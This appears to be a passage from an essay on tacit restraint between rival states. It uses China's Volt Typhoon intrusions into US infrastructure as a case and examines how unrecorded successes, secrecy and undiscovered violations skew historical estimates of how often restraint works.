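A hacking campaign that American officials call Volt Typhoon illustrates the disagreement. In February 2024, US agencies said that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of American energy, water and transport operators to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. The hackers had kept access to some of the networks for at least five years. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged such intrusions at a meeting in Geneva the previous December. American officials took the remarks as linking the intrusions to US support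 for Taiwan.

A supporter of Fischerkeller and Harknett could regard this as bargaining, in which China showed what it could do but held back. A critic could reply that the two sides clearly have no shared rule against preparing to sabotage civilian services. Several features of the case favour the critic. Tacit bargaining needs quick detection, but the lag here was five years, and access for spying can look the same as access for sabotage. The clearest signal was also given verbally, at a meeting. The argument for tacit restraint is stronger for routine espionage, where each operation is small and the two sides have had decades of practice.

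### The cases that nobody recorded

Historians cannot estimate how often tacit restraint succeeds by counting known cases. Successful restraint may leave no trace, because nothing happens and nobody signs anything, whereas a broken moratorium makes headlines. Suppose rivals attempt restraint 100 times and succeed 50 times. If historians learn of 20% of the successes and 80% of the failures, they will know of 10 successes and 40 failures, and conclude that restraint works one time in five.

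Secrecy further distorts the record. In Goddard's roundtable, Reiter points out that states that wanted secrecy at the time often conceal or destroy the documents afterwards. Evidence is likely to be scarcest for operations that are recent, small or run by authoritarian governments. Retaliation can also go unrecorded. Winter-Levy mentions reports that the Obama administration responded to Russian interference in the 2016 election with covert cyber operations. If Russia alone noticed them, a researcher would wrongly conclude that the United States had not retaliated.

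Other errors make restraint look more common than it is. A state that does not build a weapon may be holding back because its rival does, or it may not want the weapon, as the United States largely did not want biological ones. Scholars are also drawn to surprising cases, such as enemies who refuse to shoot each other, and may pay less attention to the many sectors where soldiers kept shooting. Some apparent successes are failures that nobody has discovered yet. A 1978 list of successful restraint could easily have included the ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union was secretly violating.
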